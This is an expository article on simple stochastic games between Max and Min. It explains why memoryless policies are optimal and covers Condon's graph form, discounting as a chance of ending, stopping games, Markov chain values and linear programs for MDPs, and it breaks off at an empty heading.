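# Simple stochastic games and why memoryless policies are optimal in them

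## The game in outline, and where it came from

In a simple stochastic game, two players, Max and Min, move through a finite set of positions. At each position, one player chooses an action, and chance determines where it leads and whether play ends there. Max tries to maximize the expected total reward, and Min tries to minimize it. The model belongs to the theory of stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley founded in 1953. Its best-known property is that neither player needs memory, because each can fix one action for each of their positions in advance and do as well as with any more complicated strategy.

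Two players, Max and Min, move a token on a board. Some squares belong to Max and the rest to Min. Whoever owns the square under the token picks a move from a short list for that square. The move earns Max some number of points, never fewer than zero. The players then roll dice, with odds that depend only on the square and the move. The roll may send the token to another square, leave it where it is, or end the game. The players need not alternate turns, so the token can land on five of Max's squares in a row before it reaches one of Min's.

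Engineers use such games to work out how well a system can perform in surroundings they do not control. In *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices*, Gimbert and Horn (2009) give the example of a hardware component that should avoid an error state. Min makes the driver software's choices, Max supplies the user's input, and the dice represent whatever is random in the environment. A driver based on an optimal strategy for Min keeps the chance of an error as low as possible whatever the user does. Křetínský, Ramneantu and Slivinskiy (2022) describe another use in one-player decision problems whose exact probabilities are unknown. The verification tool *PRISM-games* uses turn-based stochastic games, with two or more players, as its main probabilistic model.

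### What the players know and what they want

The game is zero-sum, meaning that Min loses whatever Max gains. It is turn-based, because only one player chooses at any given square. It also has perfect information, because both players know the rules and the odds and can see the token's position and every earlier move and roll. Backgammon has all three features, but poker lacks perfect information because the players hide their cards. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023), a textbook, counts chance as half a player, which makes this a 2½-player game.

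When players move one at a time, Min sees Max's move before replying, so Max gains nothing by keeping that move unpredictable. By contrast, suppose that Max and Min each show one side of a coin at the same moment, and Max wins a point if the sides match. A player whose choice the other can predict will lose every time, so each has to choose at random.

The players care about the expected total reward, which is the sum of all the points from the first move to the last, averaged over the dice. Suppose Max owns a single square with two moves. "Cash in" gives 3 points and ends the game. "Wait" gives 2 points, after which a fair coin either ends the game or leaves the token where it is. If Max always waits, the expected total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4. If Max plans to wait $n$ times and then cash in, the expected total is $4 - 1/2^n$, which is 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on as $n$ grows. The best plan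 is therefore to wait for as long as the game lasts. If cashing in gave 5 points instead, the totals would be $4 + 1/2^n$, and Max should cash in at once. Max has infinitely many plans in both versions, but the best one always makes the same move, so Max never needs to count.

A total of this kind can also be infinite if the players can circle for ever through squares that keep adding points. The theory allows infinity as a possible result.

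### Strategies, policies and the value

A strategy is a complete plan for one player. *Solving simple stochastic games with few coin toss positions* (Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2011) defines it as a procedure, possibly randomised, that picks a move given the history of play so far. For example, a strategy could include the rule "cash in on the third visit, unless Min went left earlier" or "toss a coin and wait if it shows heads".

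A policy is a much more restricted kind of strategy. It assigns one fixed action to each square that the player owns, and the player takes that action on every visit. Much of the literature calls this a "positional strategy". Writers on stochastic games also use the broader term "stationary strategy" for one that ignores the past but may randomise at each state.

To say what makes a strategy good one has to say against whom, and the theory takes the hardest case. Write $u_s(\sigma,\tau)$ for the expected total reward when the token starts on square $s$, Max follows the strategy $\sigma$ and Min follows $\tau$. For a given $\sigma$, the amount Max can count on is the lowest total to which any reply by Min can lead. Choosing $\sigma$ to make this amount as large as possible gives Max's guarantee. Min's side is the mirror image: for a given $\tau$ one looks at the highest total Max could reach,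 and Min chooses $\tau$ to push that ceiling down. In symbols the two numbers are

$$\sup_\sigma \inf_\tau u_s(\sigma,\tau) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \inf_\tau \sup_\sigma u_s(\sigma,\tau).$$

(The signs sup and inf stand for the largest and smallest amounts that a player can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The distinction from a plain maximum is a real one. In the example above, plans that wait a fixed number of times and then cash in come as close to 4 as one likes, and none of them reaches it.)

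Max's guarantee can never exceed Min's ceiling. If Max had a strategy that guaranteed 5 points and Min had one that held Max to 4, playing them against each other would have to give Max at least 5 points and at most 4, which is impossible. In some games the guarantee is lower than the ceiling. In the coin-matching game, for example, if the players may not randomise, Max can guarantee only 0, while Min can only hold Max to 1. In a simple stochastic game the two numbers are equal, and this common number is the value of the square. Max can secure at least this expected total against any opponent, and Min can keep any opponent from exceeding it.

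### One action per square is enough

The central claim concerns how the players can secure the value. In a finite game there is a policy $\sigma^*$ for Max and a policy $\tau^*$ for Min such that, for every starting square $s$ and all strategies $\sigma$ and $\tau$ whatsoever,

$$u_s(\sigma,\tau^*) \;\le\; \mathrm{val}(s) \;\le\; u_s(\sigma^*,\tau).$$

The right-hand half means that Max can write down one action per square, show the list to Min, stick to it, and still collect at least the value on average, even if Min remembers every roll since the start and tosses coins in secret. The left-hand half gives Min the corresponding guarantee. A single list works for all starting squares, so a player doesn't need to know where the token will begin. Gimbert and Horn state the theorem in this form for games in which Max tries to reach a target, and *Computing Fixpoints of Learned Functions* (Baldan,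 Gurke and colleagues, 2026) relies on it for games with rewards along the way.

The strategy $\sigma^*$ is optimal only in the total it guarantees. If Min plays badly, Max may earn more than with $\sigma^*$ by watching for mistakes and adapting, but this cannot raise the total that Max is sure of against a Min who makes no mistakes.

The easy argument for the claim is incomplete. It runs as follows: later moves cannot change the points already collected, and the odds from a square do not depend on how the token got there, so the past is irrelevant to the choice. But Min's behaviour may depend on the past. If Min plans to punish Max for an earlier move, Max's prospects from the same square can differ between visits, and it is far from obvious that Max can ignore this without doing worse. Also, a choice that looks best one step ahead may be bad when repeated for ever, since a player can keep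 putting off a reward and never collect it.

Small changes to the rules can make memory necessary. If the one-square game has a deadline, Max should cash in for 3 points when one move is left, because waiting earns only 2. With two moves left, Max should wait, then cash in if the game is still on, for an expected 3.5 points. The best action therefore depends on the number of moves left as well as the square. *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* (Zwick and Paterson, 1996) describes the same difficulty in a related family of games without dice, where the score is the average payment per step. When these games stop after a fixed number of steps, the optimal moves may not follow any memoryless policy.

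Zwick and Paterson also report a contrasting case, a game that Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski had studied. The players trace a path through a graph until it first closes a loop, and the score is the average payment around that loop. The past matters in this game because the path so far determines which moves will close a loop and end the game. Yet both players have optimal memoryless policies, "surprisingly perhaps", in Zwick and Paterson's words.

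The claim leaves Max with far fewer strategies to consider. Suppose Max owns 20 squares with two actions each. A memoryless policy picks one action for each square, so Max has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 of them. Now let Max use the history, and suppose for simplicity that Min owns no squares and that any of Max's squares can follow any other, including itself. There are then $20^3$ = 8,000 possible records of the first three squares, so there are $2^{8000}$ ways to make the third decision alone, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Records can grow without limit, so Max has infinitely many strategies even without randomizing.

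The theorem reduces an infinite search to a finite one, so in principle the value can be found by brute force. If Min also owns 20 two-action squares, a table with a row for each of Max's policies and a column for each of Min's has about a trillion entries. Each entry is the expected total for that pair of policies, and the value of the game is the highest of the row minimums. Zwick and Paterson describe such a table for their games. The method is impractical for large games, since 100 two-action squares already give a player about $10^{30}$ policies, but practical methods also start from the fact that the search is finite.

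Policies are also easier to use. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, remarks that following a strategy that depends on the whole history is often a huge task, whereas a stationary strategy needs only one decision rule per state. A player who follows a policy needs no record of the game, because the policy depends only on the current square.

### From Shapley to Condon

The first games in this line were harder to play than simple stochastic games. In Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), both players choose at the same moment in every state, and their pair of choices determines the payment and the odds for the next state. Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), call this the first general dynamic model of a game. Turn-based games are the special case in which one of the players has exactly one action in each state, as Raghavan explains in *Finite-Step Algorithms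 for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*.

Shapley also required a positive chance of stopping at every step, whatever the players did. With finitely many states and actions, these chances have a minimum $p > 0$, and the probability that play lasts beyond $n$ steps is at most $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a hundred, fewer than one game in 20,000 lasts beyond a thousand steps. If no single payment exceeds $M$, the expected total is at most $M/p$, so it is always finite. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, Shapley showed that every such game has a value and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, and also found a procedure for computing them. Because the players move simultaneously, these strategies may have to randomise, as in coin-matching.

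Gillette removed the chance of stopping in the 1957 paper *Stochastic games with zero stop probabilities*. Play then goes on forever and the total payment may grow without bound, so Gillette scored the game by its long-run average payment per step. Gillette concluded that both players have optimal policies in games of perfect information. The proof contained an error, which Liggett and Lippman later corrected. The conclusion fails when the players move simultaneously. Vrieze cites the Big Match, a game due to Blackwell and Ferguson, in which players scored by the long-run average need to use the history of play.

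Accounts differ on who first studied turn-based games. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* dates the first studies to the 1980s and 1990s. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, name turn-based games with rewards after Gillette, the first researcher they know of to single them out, and Gillette's 1957 paper seems to support this.

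Computer scientists took up the version in Anne Condon's *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992), which has no rewards along the way. A token moves along a directed graph with three kinds of vertex. Max picks the next vertex at a max vertex, Min picks it at a min vertex, and at an average vertex each neighbour is equally likely. The game ends if the token reaches one of two further vertices, the 0-sink and the 1-sink. Max wins if the token reaches the 1-sink, and Min wins otherwise, including when the token moves forever without reaching a sink. Condon asked how hard it is to decide, given the graph, whether Max wins with probability greater than one half when both players play optimally, a computational question that Shapley and Gillette had not asked. Many algorithms existed by then, but no one had proved that any of them runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

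The name "simple stochastic game" comes from this paper, and some authors still reserve it for Condon's graphs. Baldan and colleagues use it more broadly, for finite turn-based games with non-negative rewards, with or without a chance of stopping at each step. Condon's games are a special case of this model. If Max receives a reward of 1 for reaching the 1-sink and no other rewards, the expected total reward is the probability that Max wins.

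## The model: states, actions, rewards and missing probability

In the definition that Baldan and colleagues use, a simple stochastic game has six parts:

$$\mathcal G=(S,\,A,\,T,\,R,\,S_{\max},\,S_{\min}).$$

$S$ is a finite set of states, the squares of the board game. Every state belongs either to $S_{\max}$, where Max chooses the action, or to $S_{\min}$, where Min does. Each state $s$ has a finite set $A(s)$ of actions. This set may contain just one action, as it does for a position where only the dice matter.

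The transition function $T$ holds the odds. If the owner of $s$ picks the action $\alpha$, play moves to the state $s'$ with probability $T_\alpha(s,s')$. These numbers lie between 0 and 1, and their sum must satisfy

$$T_\alpha(s)=\sum_{s'\in S}T_\alpha(s,s')\;\le\;1.$$

An action's transition probabilities may sum to less than 1, although many models of chance require a sum of exactly 1. Play ends with the missing probability $1-T_\alpha(s)$. For example, an action that leads to one state with probability 0.5 and to another with probability 0.3 ends the game with probability 0.2.

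The reward $R_\alpha(s)$ is a nonnegative number that Max receives as soon as the owner of $s$ picks $\alpha$, even if play then ends. It depends on the state and the action but not on the random outcome that follows. This restriction loses no generality. For example, if an action gives Max 6 points when a fair coin lands heads and none when it lands tails, a fixed reward of 3 gives the same expected total.

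Some states, called final states, may have no actions. Play ends there, so the total reward still to come is 0, and it doesn't matter which player owns them. A game can end when the token reaches a final state or when an action ends it, which happens with that action's missing probability. We could use final states alone by adding a state called "end" and sending all the missing probability there. Each action's probabilities would then sum to 1, and no expected total would change. Leaving the probability out saves a state and makes it easy to see which actions can end the game.

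The total reward is always well defined because rewards are non-negative. The running total never decreases, so it either converges to a finite limit or grows to infinity. If rewards alternated between +1 and −1, the running total would alternate between 1 and 0 and have no limit.

### A game with two states

The following game has one state for each player and no final states.

| State | Owner | Action | Reward | What happens next |
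|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Max | stop | 1 | play ends |
| $a$ | Max | pass | 0 | token goes to $b$ |
| $b$ | Min | back | 0 | token goes to $a$ |
| $b$ | Min | toss | 1 | token goes to $a$ with probability ½, otherwise play ends |

In the notation of the definition, $T_{\text{pass}}(a,b)=1$, $T_{\text{back}}(b,a)=1$ and $T_{\text{toss}}(b,a)=\tfrac12$, and all other transition numbers are 0. The missing probability is 1 for "stop", ½ for "toss" and 0 for "pass" and "back".

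Max can take one point and finish, or pass in the hope that Min will toss. A toss gives Max a point and an even chance of another turn at $a$. But Min can instead hand the token back, and if Max always passes and Min always hands it back, the game never ends and Max earns nothing. Both states have value 1.

The example also shows why we can't get rid of negative rewards by adding a constant to every reward. If we add 1 to every reward in the table, stopping immediately gives Max 2 points. Passing gives Max 1 point, and Min's reply gives Max either 1 more, with the token back at $a$, or 2 more. After passing once, Max therefore has either 3 points, or 2 points and the chance to earn more. Max should now pass, although the differences between the rewards haven't changed. The players influence how long the game lasts, so adding a positive constant to every reward favors longer games.

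### Discounting as a chance of ending

Many models of decisions over time give less weight to later rewards. They multiply a reward received $i$ moves from now by $\lambda^i$, where the discount factor $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda=0.9$, then 10 points received three moves from now count as 7.29.

Missing probability gives the same number. Suppose the 10 points count in full, but play ends with probability 0.1 after every move. The game is still going three moves from now with probability $0.9^3=0.729$, so the expected reward from that move is again 7.29.

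Multiplying all the transition probabilities of a discounted game by $\lambda$ turns it into a simple stochastic game. If the probabilities for each action summed to 1 before, every action now ends play with probability $1-\lambda$. Discounting is therefore the special case in which the missing probability is the same for every action in every state. The two-state game is not an example of this case, because its four actions end play with probabilities 1, 0, 0 and ½.

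The two readings give the same expected total, which is all the players care about, but the spread of scores differs. In a game without chance events, the discounted total is certain once the players have fixed their moves. If play ends at random instead, the total can vary, because some games finish after one move and others last for fifty.

Zwick and Paterson also multiply the discounted total by $1-\lambda$, which keeps totals comparable as $\lambda$ approaches 1. An endless stream of 5-point rewards then scores 5 for every discount factor $\lambda$. Without this factor of $1-\lambda$, it would score 50 for $\lambda=0.9$ and 500 for $\lambda=0.99$.

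### Condon's form

In the strict form of Condon's reward-free graphs, every vertex except the two sinks has two outgoing edges, so play follows each edge out of an average vertex with probability 1/2.

Definitions of a simple stochastic game differ in their details. *Simple Stochastic Games* (Srivathsan) lets both edges from a vertex lead to the same vertex, while *The Complexity of Simple Stochastic Games* (Dieckelmann, 2007) requires two different ones. *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games (Full Version)* (Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues, 2020) also includes in Condon's normal form the condition that the game is certain to end. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) uses the name more broadly, for any turn-based game in which one player tries to reach a target, whatever the probabilities.

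Condon's graphs are easy to write in terms of actions and rewards. A max or min vertex becomes a state with two actions, each with reward 0, and an average vertex becomes a state with a single action that leads to each neighbour with probability ½. The 0-sink is a final state. The 1-sink has one action, which gives a reward of 1 and ends play.

Bertrand and colleagues call the choice between a graph with random vertices and a model with actions "a matter of taste and technical convenience". The graph makes it easy to count the random vertices, which is useful because some algorithms are fast when there are few of them.

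### Turning rewards into chances of winning

The opposite translation replaces rewards with chances of winning. Suppose an action has reward $R$ and missing probability $d$, with $R\le d$. Instead of giving Max $R$ points, the new action moves the token to the 1-sink, where Max wins, with probability $R$ and to the 0-sink with probability $d-R$. The rest of the transition stays the same.

Max can win only once, so the chances of winning at different moves add up in the same way as expected rewards. If $R_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th move in the original game, or 0 if play has already ended, then

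$$\Pr(\text{Max wins})=\sum_{i\ge 0}\mathbb E[R_i]=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i\ge 0}R_i\Big].$$

If some rewards are larger than the missing probabilities of their actions, we first multiply all rewards by the same small positive number. This scales every expected total by the same factor, so the players' preferences do not change.

In the two-state game, "toss" has reward 1 but missing probability only ½, so the rewards are too large. Halving them all is enough. "Stop" now has reward ½ and missing probability 1, so it leads to the 1-sink or the 0-sink with probability ½ each. "Toss" has reward ½ and missing probability ½, so it leads to the 1-sink with probability ½ and otherwise back to $a$. "Pass" and "back" have reward 0 and never end play, so they need no change. The resulting graph is in Condon's form and has six vertices: $a$, $b$, one coin for "stop", one for "toss", and the two sinks.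 All values are half what they were, so Max wins with probability ½ from either state.

The method fails when an action gives a nonzero reward but cannot end play. If "pass" gave a tenth of a point, its missing probability would still be 0, and no rescaling would reduce the reward to 0. In some games, a player can also collect one point after another forever, so the total reward is infinite and cannot be rescaled to a probability.

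The remedy is to introduce a small discount first. Every action then has some missing probability, and the rewards can shrink until they fit into it. For discounted games without dice, Zwick and Paterson scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let each move continue with probability $\lambda$. A move with reward $w$ goes to the 1-sink with probability $(1-\lambda)w$ and to the 0-sink with probability $(1-\lambda)(1-w)$. Gurvich and Miltersen extend this to games in which the moves themselves are random. (Their text prints the discount factor and its complement the wrong way round.)

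The discount changes the totals, so it has to be mild enough not to change which policies are best. Gurvich and Miltersen work out how mild for games that score the long-run average reward. For a game with $n$ states, whose rewards and probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators of at most $M$, any discount factor from

$$\beta^*=1-\frac{1}{(n!)^2\,2^{2n+3}\,M^{2n^2}}$$

up to 1 will do. Once both players have fixed their policies, the expected discounted total is a quotient of two polynomials in $\gamma=1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. Comparing two pairs of policies therefore comes down to the sign of one polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Close enough to $\gamma=0$ its lowest-order term outweighs the others, so the sign no longer changes. The bound on the coefficients shows how close is enough.

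The same argument works for total rewards. As the discount factor rises to 1, the discounted total for each pair of policies increases to the undiscounted total, so a ranking that no longer changes as the discount factor rises also holds in the limit.

The required discount factor $\beta^*$ is extremely close to 1. With two states and $M=2$, $1-\beta^*$ is 1/131,072, and with ten states and $M=10$ it is about $10^{-220}$. A computer can still write such a number down, because its number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

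### Building other odds from fair coins

The last step is to replace arbitrary probabilities with coin tosses. An action with many possible results becomes a tree of two-way branches. For instance, if an action leads to three states with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙, the first branch separates the ½ from the rest, and the second divides the rest in the ratio 2 to 1. The second branch still needs odds that one toss of a fair coin cannot give.

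Repeated coin tossing can produce probabilities that a fixed number of fair tosses cannot. In an example from Bertrand and colleagues, a vertex $u$ should lead to $v$ with probability 11/14 and to $v'$ with probability 3/14. Five fair coin tosses have 32 equally likely results, of which 11 lead to $v$, 3 lead to $v'$, and 18 send the token back to $u$ to start again. The token eventually leaves $u$ with probability 1, and it goes to $v$ in 11 cases out of 14.

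A tree with a separate branch for each of the 32 results would be wasteful, and for large denominators it would be enormous. According to Zwick and Paterson, Condon's translation had this weakness, because the new game grew with the denominators themselves rather than with their number of digits. They fix this by using the binary digits of the numerators. In binary, 11 is 1011, or 8 + 2 + 1, and 3 is 0011, or 2 + 1. A chain of coin vertices can have two exits at each of the probabilities 8/32, 4/32, 2/32 and 1/32. One exit of 8/32, one of 2/32 and one of 1/32 lead to $v$, the other exits of 2/32 and 1/32 lead to $v'$, and everything else returns to $u$. Each pair of exits needs two coin vertices, one to branch off the chain and one to split that branch in two. For a denominator of a million, which has 20 binary digits, the chain needs 40 vertices.

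### Games that are certain to end

A stopping game ends with probability 1 however the two players act. The two-state game is not a stopping game, because "pass" and "back" can keep the token moving between $a$ and $b$ forever. Křetínský and colleagues use the term "end component" for a set of states like this, where the players can keep the token inside the set if both choose suitable actions. Without Min's action "back", the game would be a stopping game, because each visit to $b$ would end play with probability ½.

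Condon wanted games of this kind because their value equations have only one solution, whereas those of the two-state game have infinitely many.

To recognise a stopping game, it is enough to check that play has some chance of ending from every state under every pair of policies. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) gives a bound on how long play can then last, which also holds when players may use their memory. Let $N$ be the number of states and $p_{\min}$ the smallest positive probability in the game. Even if the players do all they can to prolong the game, some route of at most $N$ steps leads to the end, and the token follows it with probability at least $p_{\min}^N$. The chance that play outlasts $k$ blocks of $N$ moves is therefore at most

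$$\left(1-p_{\min}^N\right)^k.$$

With ten states and fair coins, each block of ten moves ends the game with probability at least 1/1024, so fewer than one game in a hundred lasts beyond about 47,000 moves. Shapley's games have a chance of stopping at every move. A stopping game may go many moves with no chance of ending, but in both kinds of game the probability that play continues falls at least exponentially over time, so the expected total reward is finite.

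Condon's method turns any game into a stopping game by adding a tiny chance $\varepsilon$ of ending to every move. In the two-state game with its original rewards, this multiplies all the transition probabilities by $1-\varepsilon$. Max can still stop at $a$ for one point, so the value there remains 1. At $b$, Min hands the token back and it arrives with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the value there drops to $1-\varepsilon$. The players can no longer circle for ever, and each round of passing and handing back lowers Max's expected reward.

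In Condon's form, the added ending leads to the 0-sink, so it counts as a loss for Max. A play that would have won in $k$ moves still wins with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which is at least $1-k\varepsilon$. The effect is small only if $k\varepsilon$ is small, and games can be very long. Suppose the token reaches the 1-sink after 20 heads in a row and every tail sends it back to the start. Max is certain to win, but it takes about two million tosses on average. If every toss also carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing, Max's probability of winning falls from 1 to about 0.32.

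So $\varepsilon$ has to be exponentially small, and Condon builds it from coins as well. In Dieckelmann's description, each edge from $i$ to $j$ becomes a chain of $m$ coin vertices. Heads moves the token to $j$, and tails moves it to the next coin, or to the 0-sink after the last coin. Max therefore loses on this edge with probability $2^{-m}$. In a graph with $n$ vertices, chains of length $m=cn$ change Max's probability of winning by at most $2^{-(c-3)n}$ for every pair of policies.

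This is accurate enough to recover the original values exactly, because they are fractions with denominators of at most $4^n$, and two different such fractions are at least $2^{-4n}$ apart. With $c=8$ the error is at most $2^{-5n}$, so only one possible value is close enough to the computed one. *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with few Random Nodes faster using Bland's Rule* (2019) notes that the new graph is only quadratically larger.

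Even a graph with ten vertices needs 80 coins on every edge, and the added chance of losing is about one in $10^{24}$. Křetínský and colleagues call the transformation "inherently impractical" in the shorter version of their paper, *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* (2020).

The device is still useful in proofs. Berthon and colleagues apply it to parity games, in which every state has a number and Max wins if the lowest number that keeps recurring is even. They give each move into an even-numbered state a small chance of ending the game in a win for Max, and each move into an odd-numbered state a small chance of ending it in a loss. Lower numbers get much larger chances than higher ones, so the lowest recurring number almost always determines the winner.

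## Fixing a policy: from game to decision process to Markov chain

Suppose Max announces a policy before play starts and keeps to it. Max then has no decisions left, and Min faces a problem with chance but no opponent. If Min announces a policy too, only chance remains. Both simpler problems have efficient solutions, and the proofs and algorithms for the full game rely on them.

Fixing a policy means deleting the actions it does not choose. Baldan and colleagues define this operation for a policy $\pi$ on any set $S'$ of non-final states. Each state $s$ in $S'$ keeps only the action $\pi(s)$, and the other states keep all their actions. The states, rewards and transition probabilities do not change. The result is again a simple stochastic game, so the earlier definitions still apply.

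In the two-state game, fixing Min's policy "back" removes "toss" from $b$. Max can still choose between "stop" and "pass", so the game becomes a maximising Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which one player makes all the choices. Fixing Max's policy "pass" instead removes "stop" from $a$ and leaves a minimising MDP, in which only Min chooses. Fixing both policies leaves one action per state, which is a Markov chain. The game contains two maximising MDPs, two minimising ones and four chains.

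Deleting the unchosen actions works only because a policy has no memory. Suppose Max plans to pass on the first visit to $a$ and stop on the second. Then we can't delete either action, because the state $a$ no longer determines what happens next. We would first have to split $a$ into "first visit" and "second visit", and a strategy that uses the whole history may need a separate state for every possible history. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues note in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that the construction for general strategies gives an infinite chain, whereas a policy keeps the original set of states.

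Fixing a strategy that randomises but ignores the past also keeps the original states and merges the actions at a state into one averaged action. For example, if Max tosses a fair coin at $a$ to choose between "stop" and "pass", the merged action has reward ½, leads to $b$ with probability ½, and otherwise ends play.

A player cannot do better with fewer options, so deleting some of Max's actions never raises a value and deleting some of Min's never lowers one. Each minimising MDP therefore gives a lower bound on the values of the game, and each maximising MDP gives an upper bound.

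### The values of a Markov chain

With only one action per state, we can drop the action from the notation. Let $R(s)$ be the reward at $s$ and $T(s,s')$ the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. A final state has reward 0 and a row of zeros in $T$. The expected total rewards form a vector $v$ that satisfies

$$v=R+Tv,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad v(s)=R(s)+\sum_{s'}T(s,s')\,v(s').$$

The equation comes from adding up the rewards move by move. The entry of $T^n$ in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability that a token starting at $s$ is at $s'$ after $n$ moves, with play still going on. The expected reward from the next move is then $(T^nR)(s)$, and the total is

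$$v=R+TR+T^2R+\cdots$$

Multiplying this sum by $T$ and adding $R$ gives the same sum again.

If the series $I+T+T^2+\cdots$ converges, it is the inverse of $I-T$, and $v=(I-T)^{-1}R$. The entries of the inverse are expected numbers of visits. For the pair pass/toss, with the states in the order $a$, $b$,

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I-T)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\ 1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

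On average, counting the start, a token that starts at $a$ visits each state twice, and a token that starts at $b$ visits $a$ once and $b$ twice. Only visits to $b$ earn a point, so both values are 2.

The matrix $I-T$ has an inverse exactly when play ends with probability 1 from every state. If play is certain to end, the entries of $T^n$ shrink to 0. Since

$$(I-T)(I+T+\cdots+T^{n-1})=I-T^n,$$

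the right-hand side tends to $I$ and the series gives the inverse. For the converse, let $h(s)$ be the probability that play from $s$ never ends. To go on for ever from $s$, play has to move to some state and go on for ever from there, so $h=Th$ and $(I-T)h=0$. If $h$ is not zero everywhere, $I-T$ turns a nonzero vector into zero and cannot have an inverse.

Chains from discounted games and stopping games always meet this condition. For games in Condon's form, *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (2024) defines a stopping game as one in which, under any pair of policies, the chain's only recurrent classes are the two sinks. A recurrent class is a set of states that the token never leaves once it enters, and within which it keeps returning to every state.

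The pair pass/back fails the condition. Max never earns a reward under it, so the true values are (0, 0). But the equations reduce to $v(a)=v(b)$, so every vector with equal entries solves them, including (1, 1) and (1000, 1000).

In general, the true values are the least non-negative solution. Suppose $x$ is any non-negative vector with $x=R+Tx$. Substituting the equation into itself $n-1$ times gives

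$$x=R+TR+\cdots+T^{n-1}R+T^nx.$$

The last term is non-negative, so $x$ is at least as large as the sum of the first $n$ terms of the total reward. This holds for every $n$, so $x\ge v$. A solution is too large when the remainder $T^nx$ does not shrink to 0. In the pass/back chain with $x=(1,1)$, the remainder equals $x$ for every $n$.

The least solution may also be infinite. If "back" earned a tenth of a point, the equations for pass/back would be $v(a)=v(b)$ and $v(b)=0.1+v(a)$, which no finite numbers satisfy. The total reward is infinite from both states.

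A chain can therefore be solved in two stages. The first stage depends only on which moves are possible and which rewards are positive. States from which the token can never reach a positive reward have value 0, and states from which it can reach a recurrent class containing a positive reward have value infinity. The token cannot stay among the remaining states for ever, so the second stage finds their values by solving a system of linear equations with exactly one solution. Baldan and colleagues use the same division into zero, infinite and remaining states in a proof about games with estimated probabilities. If the rewards and probabilities are fractions, the finite values are fractions too, because each is a quotient of two determinants by Cramer's rule.

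### The four policy pairs

The table gives the values at $(a,b)$ for each pair of policies in the two-state game.

| | Min plays back | Min plays toss |
|---|---|---|
| **Max plays stop** | (1, 1) | (1, 1.5) |
| **Max plays pass** | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

If Max stops, the value at $a$ is 1 whatever Min does. The value at $b$ is then 1 under "back", which moves the token to $a$, and 1.5 under "toss", which gives one point immediately and an even chance of another at $a$. The two entries for "pass" come from the chains solved above.

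A best response to a fixed policy is a strategy that does as well as possible against it from every starting state. Comparing entries within a row gives Min's best responses. "Back" is the best response to both "stop" and "pass", because it gives 1 instead of 1.5 at $b$ against "stop", and 0 instead of 2 against "pass". Max's best responses, found by comparing entries within a column, are "stop" against "back" and "pass" against "toss".

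In the pair stop/back, each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player can do better from any starting state by changing policy alone. Such a pair is called a saddle point.

The table compares policies only with other policies, not with strategies that use memory. Once Max fixes "stop", however, Min is the only player in an MDP, and in an MDP with non-negative rewards some policy is optimal among all strategies. Hartmanns and colleagues state this for a player who maximises the expected total and for one who minimises it. So no strategy of Min's can push the total below (1, 1) against "stop", and no strategy of Max's can raise it above (1, 1) against "back". Both states of the game therefore have value 1. Proving that every finite game has a saddle point in policies takes a further argument about two players.

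The zero in the table depends on how we score a game that never ends. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) covers two conventions. The first, which we use here, adds up the rewards along the way. The second, which the paper describes as standard in the literature, assigns an infinite total to any play that never reaches its target. This second convention suits problems where the numbers are costs and failing to finish is the worst outcome.

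If the target is ending the game, the second convention changes the pass/back entry from (0, 0) to (∞, ∞). Min's best response to "pass" is then "toss", and Max's best response to "back" is "pass". The saddle point moves to pass/toss, and both states have value 2.

### A linear program for Max

A large MDP has too many policies to list in a table, but a linear program can find its values directly. A linear program looks for the smallest or largest value of a linear expression among all numbers that satisfy given linear inequalities. When Min's policy is fixed and Max makes the choices, the program is

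$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{s}v(s)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & v(s)\ge R_\alpha(s)+\sum_{s'}T_\alpha(s,s')\,v(s')\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } \alpha\in A(s),\\ & v(s)\ge 0\quad\text{for every state } s.\end{aligned}$$

Bertrand and colleagues explain the idea behind programs of this kind with two numbers. The larger of $y$ and $z$ is the smallest $x$ that satisfies both $x\ge y$ and $x\ge z$. In the same way, the inequalities make $v(s)$ at least as large as the value of each action, and minimising makes it equal to the largest of these values.

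Suppose Min has fixed "toss". The inequalities are $v(a)\ge 1$ for "stop", $v(a)\ge v(b)$ for "pass" and $v(b)\ge 1+\tfrac12v(a)$ for "toss". The last two give $v(a)\ge 1+\tfrac12v(a)$, so $v(a)\ge 2$ and then $v(b)\ge 2$. The smallest solution is (2, 2), which matches Max's best response in the table.

Any vector that satisfies the inequalities is an upper bound on what Max can earn, even if it is not the smallest. For example, (3, 3) satisfies them, so Max cannot earn more than 3 on average against "toss". Chatterjee and colleagues use such vectors as certificates. After a complicated program has computed its answer, a much simpler program can check the inequalities. They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that passing the check guarantees the bound.

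If Max can earn an infinite total from some state, no finite vector satisfies all the inequalities. Software therefore first searches the graph of possible moves for such states and removes them.

### A linear program for Min

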